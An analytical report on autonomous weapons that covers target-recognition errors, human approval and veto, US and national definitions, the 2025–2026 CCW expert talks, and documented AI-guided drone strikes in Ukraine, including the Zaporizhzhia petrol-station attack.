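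CSIS gives a more favourable account and reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Its evidence came from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to be optimistic. It also found that the models need constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy changes its methods of deception. Software that recognises older decoys may therefore fail against newer ones.

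Clutter causes both false detections and missed targets. A tank stands out in an open desert. In a village, the sensor also picks up walls, sheds and tractors, which could match the target by chance, and branches may hide half the tank, so that it matches less well. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 review in which ATR performed reliably in good weather against a plain background. False detections rose significantly when the weather worsened and the background became cluttered.

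Unfamiliar conditions are a problem for the same reason that mine detectors trained in Italy did worse in the United States. Developers need examples of each target in many settings and kinds of weather, and such examples were scarce in 2017, partly because armed forces classified their data. The war in Ukraine has since produced a large amount of footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it. This should help software to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, but it will probably help less with other vehicles in a desert or a large city.

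### A ship's gun and a loitering munition, step by step

The Phalanx is an American gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a type of drone that circles over an area and dives into a target it finds there. Its targets are air-defence radars. The table compares the two weapons at each step of the kill chain, with the Phalanx in automatic mode.

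| Step | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The crew sets the range of speeds the gun may fire at, and a commander switches on automatic mode | The crew sets the area, the route and the kinds of target, and launches the munition |
| Find | The gun's radar detects an object | The munition's seeker picks up a radar signal in the area |
| Fix | The radar measures distance and direction | The seeker finds where the signal comes from |
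| Track | The computer works out the object's speed and path | The seeker keeps following the signal |
| Target | The computer tests whether the object is a threat and chooses the most urgent one | The computer may rank signals by stored rules, and turns to secondary targets if it finds no priority ones |
| Engage | The gun fires unless a supervisor stops it | The munition dives into the radar |
| Assess | The radar keeps watching the target | The munition has destroyed itself, so people have to check by other means |

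According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship within the set range of speeds. It does not fire at an airliner passing at a distance, because the airliner's predicted path does not lead to the ship.

This target profile describes only how an object moves, so a missile and a small aircraft diving at the ship at the same speed would match it equally well. The gun therefore has to track an object before identifying it, whereas the Harpy's seeker detects and identifies in a single step because it reacts only to radar signals.

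Some larger air-defence systems also send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, because an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transmitter may not answer either. Guns like the Phalanx usually lack this equipment. Crews of air-defence systems generally reduce the risk of hitting civilian and friendly aircraft by loading their flight paths and working out zones where it is safe to fire.

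Once the commander switches a Phalanx to automatic mode, it can attack without any further human decision. A supervisor can still stop the gun, but a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds. Systems that protect tanks leave even less time. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop typical anti-tank missiles only if they are fired from at least 400 metres away. The tank's crew could not approve each shot that quickly, though they can switch the system off.

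After launching a Harpy, the crew makes no further decisions about the attack and cannot stop it. A later version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, so the crew's decision may be nine hours old when the munition attacks. In that time the enemy might have moved a radar next to a hospital, or the two sides might have agreed a ceasefire, but neither would change the radar signal.

Another descendant, the Harop, also carries cameras. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this mode "human-in-the-loop", although the power they describe is a veto. They identified only four loitering weapons in service in 2017, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves. Users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences.

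### Recognising a radar and judging a person

Air-defence radars and tanks are military by design, and that design also gives them recognisable signals and shapes. A sensor can therefore measure features closely connected with their legal status, which makes a correct match legally relevant. The match doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful, because a tank may be parked beside a school, and the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target.

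An attacker learns much less from a match when the target is a person. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, but not once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man with a rifle beside a road may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep, and he may look the same in each case. Whether he is a lawful target depends on what he is doing, why, and for whom.

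Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen found that used automatic target recognition (ATR) against people, and their software could detect humans but not distinguish soldiers from civilians. One of them, Samsung's SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise arms held high as surrender. Someone who was too badly hurt to raise both arms, or who dropped a weapon and lay down, would not match that pose.

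Software in 2017 could recognise simple actions such as running but could not work out why a person was running. Current AI can describe a scene in far more detail, but a few seconds of video may not contain enough evidence to tell whether a running man is fleeing or attacking. A human analyst with only the same video would also be guessing.

Some lawyers conclude that letting a sentry gun fire by itself would always be unlawful. Others argue that it depends on the place. In the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, for example, a commander might reasonably assume that no civilians are present, so the gun would not have to distinguish them from soldiers. This argument relies on the judgement of the person who declares the area empty rather than on the gun's ability to identify civilians. It is reasonable for a fenced and mined strip that soldiers watch constantly, but much weaker for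 a town whose residents have been ordered to leave, because some people always stay.

### How many wrong attacks to expect

Suppose several loitering munitions watch a road for tanks and attack everything that matches their profile. The expected number of wrong attacks is

*E* = *r* × *t* × *f*

where *r* is the number of non-targets that pass per hour, *t* is the number of hours the munitions spend on station, and *f* is the false-match rate, the share of non-targets that the software mistakes for targets. If 40 civilian vehicles pass each hour for three hours and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for tanks, then

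*E* = 40 × 3 × 0.01 = 1.2

With a 1 per cent error rate, the munitions would attack more than one civilian vehicle per mission on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent.

The result also depends on whether any tanks turn up. The munition can attack only once. If no tank comes, there is a 70 per cent chance that it will hit a civilian vehicle during the three hours. If two tanks pass each hour and the software recognises 90 per cent of them, real matches arrive at 1.8 an hour and false ones at 0.4. The chance that the first match is false is then 0.4 ÷ 2.2, or about 18 per cent. The same weapon is roughly four times as likely to hit a civilian vehicle on a road where the enemy has no tanks, so good intelligence about the area matters as much as good software.

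The false-match rate is the hardest of the three numbers to know because, as with mine detectors, a test measures it only for objects and conditions similar to those tested. If rain and a cluttered background raise the rate to 5 per cent, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to six.

Errors may also come in groups. If one model of lorry resembles the profile, a convoy of twelve such lorries may produce twelve false matches in a few minutes. This grouping can make the worst day much worse even if the long-run average stays the same.

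The formula counts only attacks on the wrong object. It omits bystanders killed in an attack on a real tank, and munitions aimed at the right target that hit something else.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People usually control these weapons by approving each attack, keeping a veto, or setting limits before the weapon starts. Many systems combine these methods.

A weapon that requires approval attacks only after a person agrees, while one subject to a veto attacks unless a person stops it in time. If the operator is distracted or loses the radio link, the attack is therefore prevented under approval but goes ahead under a veto. In the calculation, either kind of control multiplies the expected number of wrong attacks by the share of false matches that the person fails to stop. An operator who catches nine out of ten reduces 1.2 expected wrong attacks to 0.12, while one who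 approves everything leaves the number at 1.2.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun that its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed to identify, select and engage targets by itself, including giving a spoken warning. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective users worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. DODAAM said that all its customers used this mode. However, the gun can still fire without an operator, and the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have of how customers set it.

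Human decisions can also introduce errors. On 3 July 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a warplane descending towards them. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the case to argue that human supervision can't be relied on to prevent mistakes without good training and displays that people can understand in an emergency. The warning is fair, but one disaster can't show whether crews prevent more mistakes than they cause.

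Limits set in advance affect individual terms of the formula. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time for the munitions above the road, assuming that no tanks appear.

| Limit | Change | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 vehicles an hour, 3 hours, 1% false matches | 1.2 |
| Area | A side road with 10 vehicles an hour | 0.3 |
| Duration | Half an hour | 0.2 |
| Target type | A narrower profile with 0.2% false matches | 0.24 |
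| Area, duration and type together | All three changes | 0.01 |
| Number of attacks | At most one | 0.7 |

A cap on the number of attacks is the only one of these limits that still works when the estimates are wrong, though it seems the weakest. It restricts how much harm a mistake can do, while the others reduce the chance of making one. If the convoy of twelve similar lorries arrives, the munitions will hit one of them instead of twelve.

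Armed forces use all of these in some form. The land version of the Phalanx may fire only at incoming projectiles, while the version on ships can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles, and its radar reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to check whether civilians or friendly troops may be in that area, and sets an altitude and a minimum flight time to stop the missile from searching too soon.

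The time limit varies widely between weapons. The American Switchblade can loiter for ten minutes and the Harpy NG for nine hours. A weapon that loiters longer encounters more passing vehicles, and the commander's knowledge from launch becomes more out of date. Stop Killer Robots found in 2021 that weapons were operating for longer, over larger areas, in larger groups and with a wider variety of target profiles. Each of these changes increases the expected number of wrong attacks unless the software improves enough to compensate. Limiting each munition to one attack gives little protection if an army launches fifty together.

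### What armed forces were using in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented systems in Ukraine automate tracking and engaging targets but not selecting them. An operator finds a target on video and marks it, and the drone stores the image and steers into the target even if it moves. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy". A speaker at CSIS's public discussion *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explained that the equipment is a small add-on to an ordinary drone, usually a chip and sometimes a camera.

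Armies want the add-on because it works under jamming. CSIS reported that automating the final approach and other navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from people who make and use the drones, and they counted a strike as successful if it hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point. That may be good enough against a vehicle in a field, but on a busy street the radius may include other people. According to an estimate that Breaking Defense relayed, Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, compared with about 0.5 per cent the year before.

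Manufacturers' descriptions are much weaker evidence. The maker of the Mini Harpy says that an operator can stop an attack up to the last moment, but it also advertises a "fully autonomous" option without explaining what that includes. Promotional material for the Blowfish, a small Chinese armed helicopter, describes groups that attack autonomously once they receive an order, but also lists human approval before each attack as a feature. By contrast, the head of the firm behind the Drone 40 says that it will never attack without human confirmation. Stop Killer Robots, which collected these examples, points out that some companies promote their weapons' autonomy while others play it down. Promotional material can therefore exaggerate or understate what a weapon does, and it never shows which mode soldiers use.

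Claims by officials and specialists need similar care. The Strategist, an Australian security journal, reports Beskrestnov's view that new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones recognise targets with onboard AI, guide themselves at the end of the flight and are already in extensive use. This description could fit a drone that finds its own target or one that helps an operator find it.

In a CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar (2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found enough computing power to run recognition software, but no equipment through which an operator could control the drones. The V2Us also seemed to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups with the help of visual markings. A year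 earlier, CSIS had found that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield.

A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering a drone, but not that the drone chose its target, since it could have been flying to stored coordinates. There is more specific evidence from a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six that flew together without transmitting any radio signals. Ukrainian officials said that its Nvidia computer, a type that costs a few hundred dollars, was not encrypted, so experts could see the stored images of terrain and the code showing what kinds of object the software had learned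 to attack.

Only part of this account has been independently confirmed. *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the public information about its code comes from the Ukrainian side. Still, code that lists kinds of target is stronger evidence of independent target selection than a missing antenna, and it makes this the most likely explanation.

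According to investigators, a person chose the petrol station before launch, and the drone's software then searched there for objects it had learned to recognise, reportedly propane tanks. The person therefore selected the place and the software selected the object within it, although news reports such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) called the drone fully autonomous. Correctly recognising a propane tank does not show that a petrol station is a lawful target. Whoever programmed the flight had to make that judgement, and nobody could revise it when people appeared nearby because the drone had no radio link.

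The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached its target, because it failed to get around a building next to the station. The immediate failure was in steering, so a test of how well the software recognised propane tanks would not have revealed it. Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. Her April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can include the wounded.

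Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests. A month later, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

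## What national rules and treaty talks require for each category

American policy on autonomy in weapons and the rules states have drafted in Geneva depend mainly on who selects a target and who applies force to it. Hardly any special rules apply to a machine just because it flies itself or checks its own engine, or to software that only gathers information. Most of the argument is about what counts as selecting a target, because that determines whether the rules cover a weapon such as the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

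### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Defense Department's policy for its own forces. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version on 25 January 2023. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* still cited the 2023 version in August 2026.

The 2023 version still defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

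As long as a person makes that selection, the weapon may do nearly everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting the operator to them, prioritizing the selected ones, timing the shot and steering itself into the target. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fires it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they chose. The Ukrainian drones that steer into a target marked by an operator would be semi-autonomous too. A weapon whose operator glances at each target the software proposes and approves it would also qualify, because the definition doesn't specify how carefully the operator must select.

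The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, no matter what the platforms do autonomously. It therefore exempts both an unarmed robot that carries supplies and one that finds buried explosives and marks them for removal, although finding explosives is a mission task.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement if the military need is urgent. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including supervised defences against incoming missiles and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

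| Machine | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot that drives itself or finds mines | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that steers into a target an operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Weapon that finds and ranks targets but leaves the choice to an operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision | Autonomous | Exempt |
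| Munition that searches an area for radars and attacks any match | Autonomous | Yes |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review only if they have no mode designed for autonomous use. An American sentry gun built like the Super aEgis II would need the review, even if every unit kept the password switched on.

A weapon that passes the review may select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. The directive instead requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if they cannot. Meeting this requirement depends as much on navigation as on target recognition. The 2012 version also prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to select its own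 targets because it had lost contact with its operator.

### Britain, China and Switzerland

Other governments have classified the same weapons differently. In 2018 Britain told the Geneva talks that a gun like the Phalanx could detect a target from parameters people had given it, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. According to Sari, Britain thought detection was easy to automate and raised fewer concerns than selection. So the Phalanx was an autonomous weapon under the American definition (though exempt from the review) but not under the British one. Britain moved closer to the American wording in 2023, when it joined the United States and others in proposing treaty articles about weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force".

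China's 2018 position paper defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly, requiring five features: the weapon is lethal, needs no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect. The Harpy meets some of these conditions, since nobody can call it off after launch, but it does not learn. Hardly any existing weapon would meet all five, so a ban based on this definition would require armed forces to give up very little.

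Switzerland adopted the Red Cross definition word for word. It took the functional approach at the 2018 talks, saying that what matters is "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously".

### From "select and engage" to "identify, select, and engage"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties. In 2023 those states asked the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

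In 2019 the group agreed that autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. The word "or" meant that automating any one of the three functions was enough to meet this criterion. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to describe them as weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

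Delegations then argued about "and/or". Some wanted to keep it because they feared a narrow text would create loopholes. Others wanted "and" so that the text would not restrict weapons that armed forces already used lawfully. The chair avoided the choice in May 2025 by shortening the phrase to "select and engage". He reasoned that a weapon usually has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already included identifying.

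The compromise lasted about half a year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a disarmament group's record of the September 2025 session, describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the week. Many delegations supported the short version, but some states replied that identifying and selecting are distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

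The Red Cross proposed restoring "identify", although its own 2015 definition of selecting had included identifying. Under its proposed definition, a system identifies a target by scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object against a target profile that people set beforehand.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored the word "identify" but not its definition. It covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It also covered such weapons when an operator sets the parameters of the target. Without this addition, a state could argue that a Harpy's crew had identified the target by loading the radar signatures. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that a few observers at a January meeting thought the addition inadequate.

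### When a person identifies and the machine selects

Suppose an analyst watching drone video marks six vehicles scattered over a valley as enemy tanks. A loitering munition receives their positions and pictures, chooses which tank to attack and when, and dives into it without human approval. The analyst has identified the targets, and the munition selects and engages them. The table applies each wording to this weapon.

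| Text | What the machine must be able to do | Does the weapon count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Identify, select or engage | Yes |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Yes |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | Yes, on a plain reading |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | No, if the analyst did all the identifying |

According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a text that would leave out weapons that select and engage targets autonomously and rely on users only to identify them.

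The munition's choice of tank can determine who gets hurt. If one of the six tanks is parked beside a clinic, attacking it may be unlawful even if the analyst identified all six correctly. The December wording would not require anyone to apply the special rules for autonomous weapons to the munition that makes this choice, though the ordinary law of war would still apply to the people who launched it.

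Sari doubts that this is a real gap. He thinks that if people have done all the identifying, including confirming the particular object to attack, they have in effect also selected the targets, and the machine only carries out their decision. He would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and ask which tasks people complete before activation and which they hand over to the machine. His argument works if the analyst's mark means "attack this", but it is weaker if the mark means only "this is a tank", because then no person has decided whether attacking the tank is worth the danger to people nearby.

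Part of the difficulty is that the group never agreed on what "identify" means. Sari found five meanings in its records:

- detecting that an object is there
- matching an object against a stored target profile
- recognising a particular target that someone has already chosen
- drawing up the target profile before launch
- deciding that an object is a lawful target

In the valley example, the analyst matched the vehicles to the category "tank", but the munition has to detect a vehicle at the position it was given and recognise it from the picture. If either of those counts as identifying, the munition performs all three functions and even the December text covers it. If identifying means deciding that a target is lawful, hardly any existing weapons do it, so a text that requires all three functions would cover almost none of them.

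Requiring all three usefully excludes decision-support software, which applies no force, and fire-and-forget missiles, which carry out a person's decision. But a weapon could also fall outside the text if its operator performed one of the steps in name only. An operator might approve proposed targets as quickly as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, leaving nearly all the work to the software.

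### The report of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari quotes the report's definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging ...", resulting in loss of life. It applies when no "human being operating the system" intervenes.

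The word "capable" widens the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A sentry gun with an autonomous mode is therefore capable of all three functions even if its owner never uses that mode. The munition in the valley is too, if its software could have found the tanks without the analyst. A weapon with this capability meets the definition even when someone uses it only to destroy equipment.

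The definition also excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or the specific group of targets, that it will engage. Naming a category such as "tanks" is not enough. This exception resembles the American class of semi-autonomous weapons, which also depends on individual targets and specific groups.

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 1 September session, Norway explained how it understood the exception. It considered a single enemy vehicle with a known number plate a specific target, and a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road a specific group. It did not consider three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield a group, even if an operator had determined each of them. The chair's closing explanation was similar but less detailed,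 and used the example of a formation that the attackers themselves had identified.

On Norway's reading, the six scattered tanks are not a group, so the exception doesn't apply and the munition counts if it is capable of all three functions. If the same tanks were driving in convoy, the munition would not count, even though it would still select which tank to hit and a clinic beside the road would be in as much danger as one in the valley.

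Bangladesh warned that the words "specific group" could let the system pick individual targets that nobody had determined. It asked for "a group of specific targets" instead, but the chair kept "specific group".

According to another United Nations transcript, Ireland raised a different concern on 31 August, that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil therefore proposed that the exception should also depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack. This seems a sensible precaution for a munition that can loiter for nine hours.

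Several states objected. Israel argued that the essential question is who determines the target, so timing should not matter. Singapore said that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, since the weather may change and the enemy may react. It suggested taking account of the anticipated circumstances instead. China pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. The operator of such a weapon cannot know when it will go off, so China thought the proposal would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the definition.

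Under the exception, whether the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is an autonomous weapon can depend on what counts as its target. If the target was one of the propane tanks that the software searched for, the person who planned the flight had chosen only a category, and the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. A government that wanted to avoid the label could argue that the target was the petrol station, which a person had determined. The chair's explanation supports treating the drone as autonomous, because the software determined which object within the category to attack.

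### Human judgement and control

In 2025 the chair asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their control beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the questions. The December 2025 text left room for control beforehand. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and recommended that states take measures including these:

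- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person makes the legal assessments
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example through learning in the field
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects

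None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack, so a state could comply by setting strict limits on target type, duration, area and number of attacks and then letting the weapon work alone. These same limits reduced the expected number of wrong attacks in the example of munitions watching a road.

The text was also mostly advisory. Acheson reports that some observers objected to wording that recommended legal reviews, testing and training rather than requiring them. The word "significantly" also raised concern because it could allow a weapon to make small changes to its own mission.

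According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft report of July 2026 was more detailed in some respects. The draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. These requirements address the gap between Italian and American pictures, which made some mine detectors look better than they were.

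The final report kept a requirement of human judgement and control, with measures for putting it into practice, as the chair told delegates preparing the next conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text lacked important paragraphs from earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

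States can still interpret the requirement very differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but each state should choose its own forms and methods. If every state does so, two armies could use the same munition under very different supervision and both claim to have complied.

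### Operational tasks and information gathering

The only particular functions the December 2025 text refers to are identification, selection and engagement. It has no rule specifically for navigation, fault detection or power management.

On the last day of the talks, Türkiye sought to keep navigation free of restrictions. It stated for the record that paragraph 36(d) of the report does not rule out autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Navigation is easy to classify as an operational task, but self-protection is harder to place because a drone might protect itself by turning away, jamming a radar or shooting.

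Some of the general rules still depend on operational tasks. Spoofing could lead a weapon outside its perimeter, and a lost radio link could stop operators from switching it off.

A change to an operational task may also trigger a legal review. Under the December text, states should review modifications that significantly change either the targeting functions or the weapon's anticipated effects. New navigation software that doubled a munition's range would leave target recognition unchanged but could put many more people within reach, which seems a good reason to review it. A broad rule on effects is also better suited to failures in steering, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

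Most information gathering falls outside the definition because it applies no force. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of software that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects in view, which it calls an assistance role. The software behind the Gospel would fall outside the definition for the same reason, however much it influenced the choice of target.

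The phrase "operating together" may bring some of these tools back in. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari understands as ones that a weapon needs to work. A weather station may help a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one drone may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and a third machine may attack, and these roles may change between missions. Sari worries that an unarmed sensor could then count as part of a weapon simply because it can contribute. States might have to include such a sensor in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

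### The Red Cross proposals

In August 2026 the Red Cross endorsed the draft report as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that react to the presence, proximity or contact of people, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

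Both additions depend on the target rather than on the function the machine performs. Many existing autonomous weapons would remain legal under the ICRC's proposals. The Phalanx could still shoot at missiles, and the Harpy could still hunt military radars. A munition that recognises tanks would also remain legal, even though an attack may kill the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle. A sentry gun that fires at people by itself would be illegal, although it might automate the same steps as the Phalanx.

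The Red Cross supports banning autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations. Those at risk include civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The best case for an autonomous sentry gun is a fenced and guarded border strip, which addresses the danger to civilians but not to wounded soldiers. The Red Cross also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire such weapons once they existed.

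Its argument for the other addition is that the legal status of some objects can change. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to its usual route by noon. The bus may be a lawful target only while the army is using it, but its shape is the same all day. A tank remains a military object, so the restriction makes an old target profile less dangerous, though it would not protect people in a clinic beside the tank. The restriction would also stop forces from using an autonomous weapon against a civilian lorry full of ammunition, even though the law may allow them to attack it by other means.

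The Red Cross noted that earlier versions of the chair's text had included such a restriction. The December version referred only to "military objects", which leaves it unclear whether the bus qualifies while carrying troops. The full restriction would make the petrol station case much simpler. A propane tank is not military by nature, so an autonomous weapon could not lawfully search for one, no matter who had chosen the place.

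### States for and against binding rules

Support for negotiations grew during the last year of the expert group. In September 2025, Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the convention and three observer states. These states, which included France, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Pakistan, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

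Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Such totals overstate agreement on what a treaty should contain, because being "open to" negotiation is a weak commitment and a state can want to negotiate an instrument without wanting a binding one. Germany and France had both joined Brazil's statement, but Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol at the Review Conference, and France proposed a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts.

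The strongest supporters of a binding protocol included Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that states had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria added that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation, and that another round of discussion without negotiations would settle nothing.

Russia replied that existing law applies in full to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomy could even reduce harm. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. According to two European Union diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Israel also resisted binding rules.

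Some of these states had nevertheless proposed their own prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles in which eleven states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, based prohibitions and other measures on existing international humanitarian law. China took a less definite position, supporting the development of rules within the convention and calling for a mandate that all sides could accept.

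The two camps disagree mainly about whether existing law is clear enough. The law clearly forbids attacks on civilians, with or without autonomy, but it is less clear about when someone must verify the target. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object attacked, so a commander cannot complete the check at launch if the weapon has yet to find its target. According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete the check before launch. Disagreement among specialists about such a basic step supports the case for new rules, although states could also clarify the law without a treaty.

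### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. The experts had recommended that the conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Under consensus, a single government could block negotiations on a treaty.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays press accounts of the week. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the final hours, countries that had wanted binding rules, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

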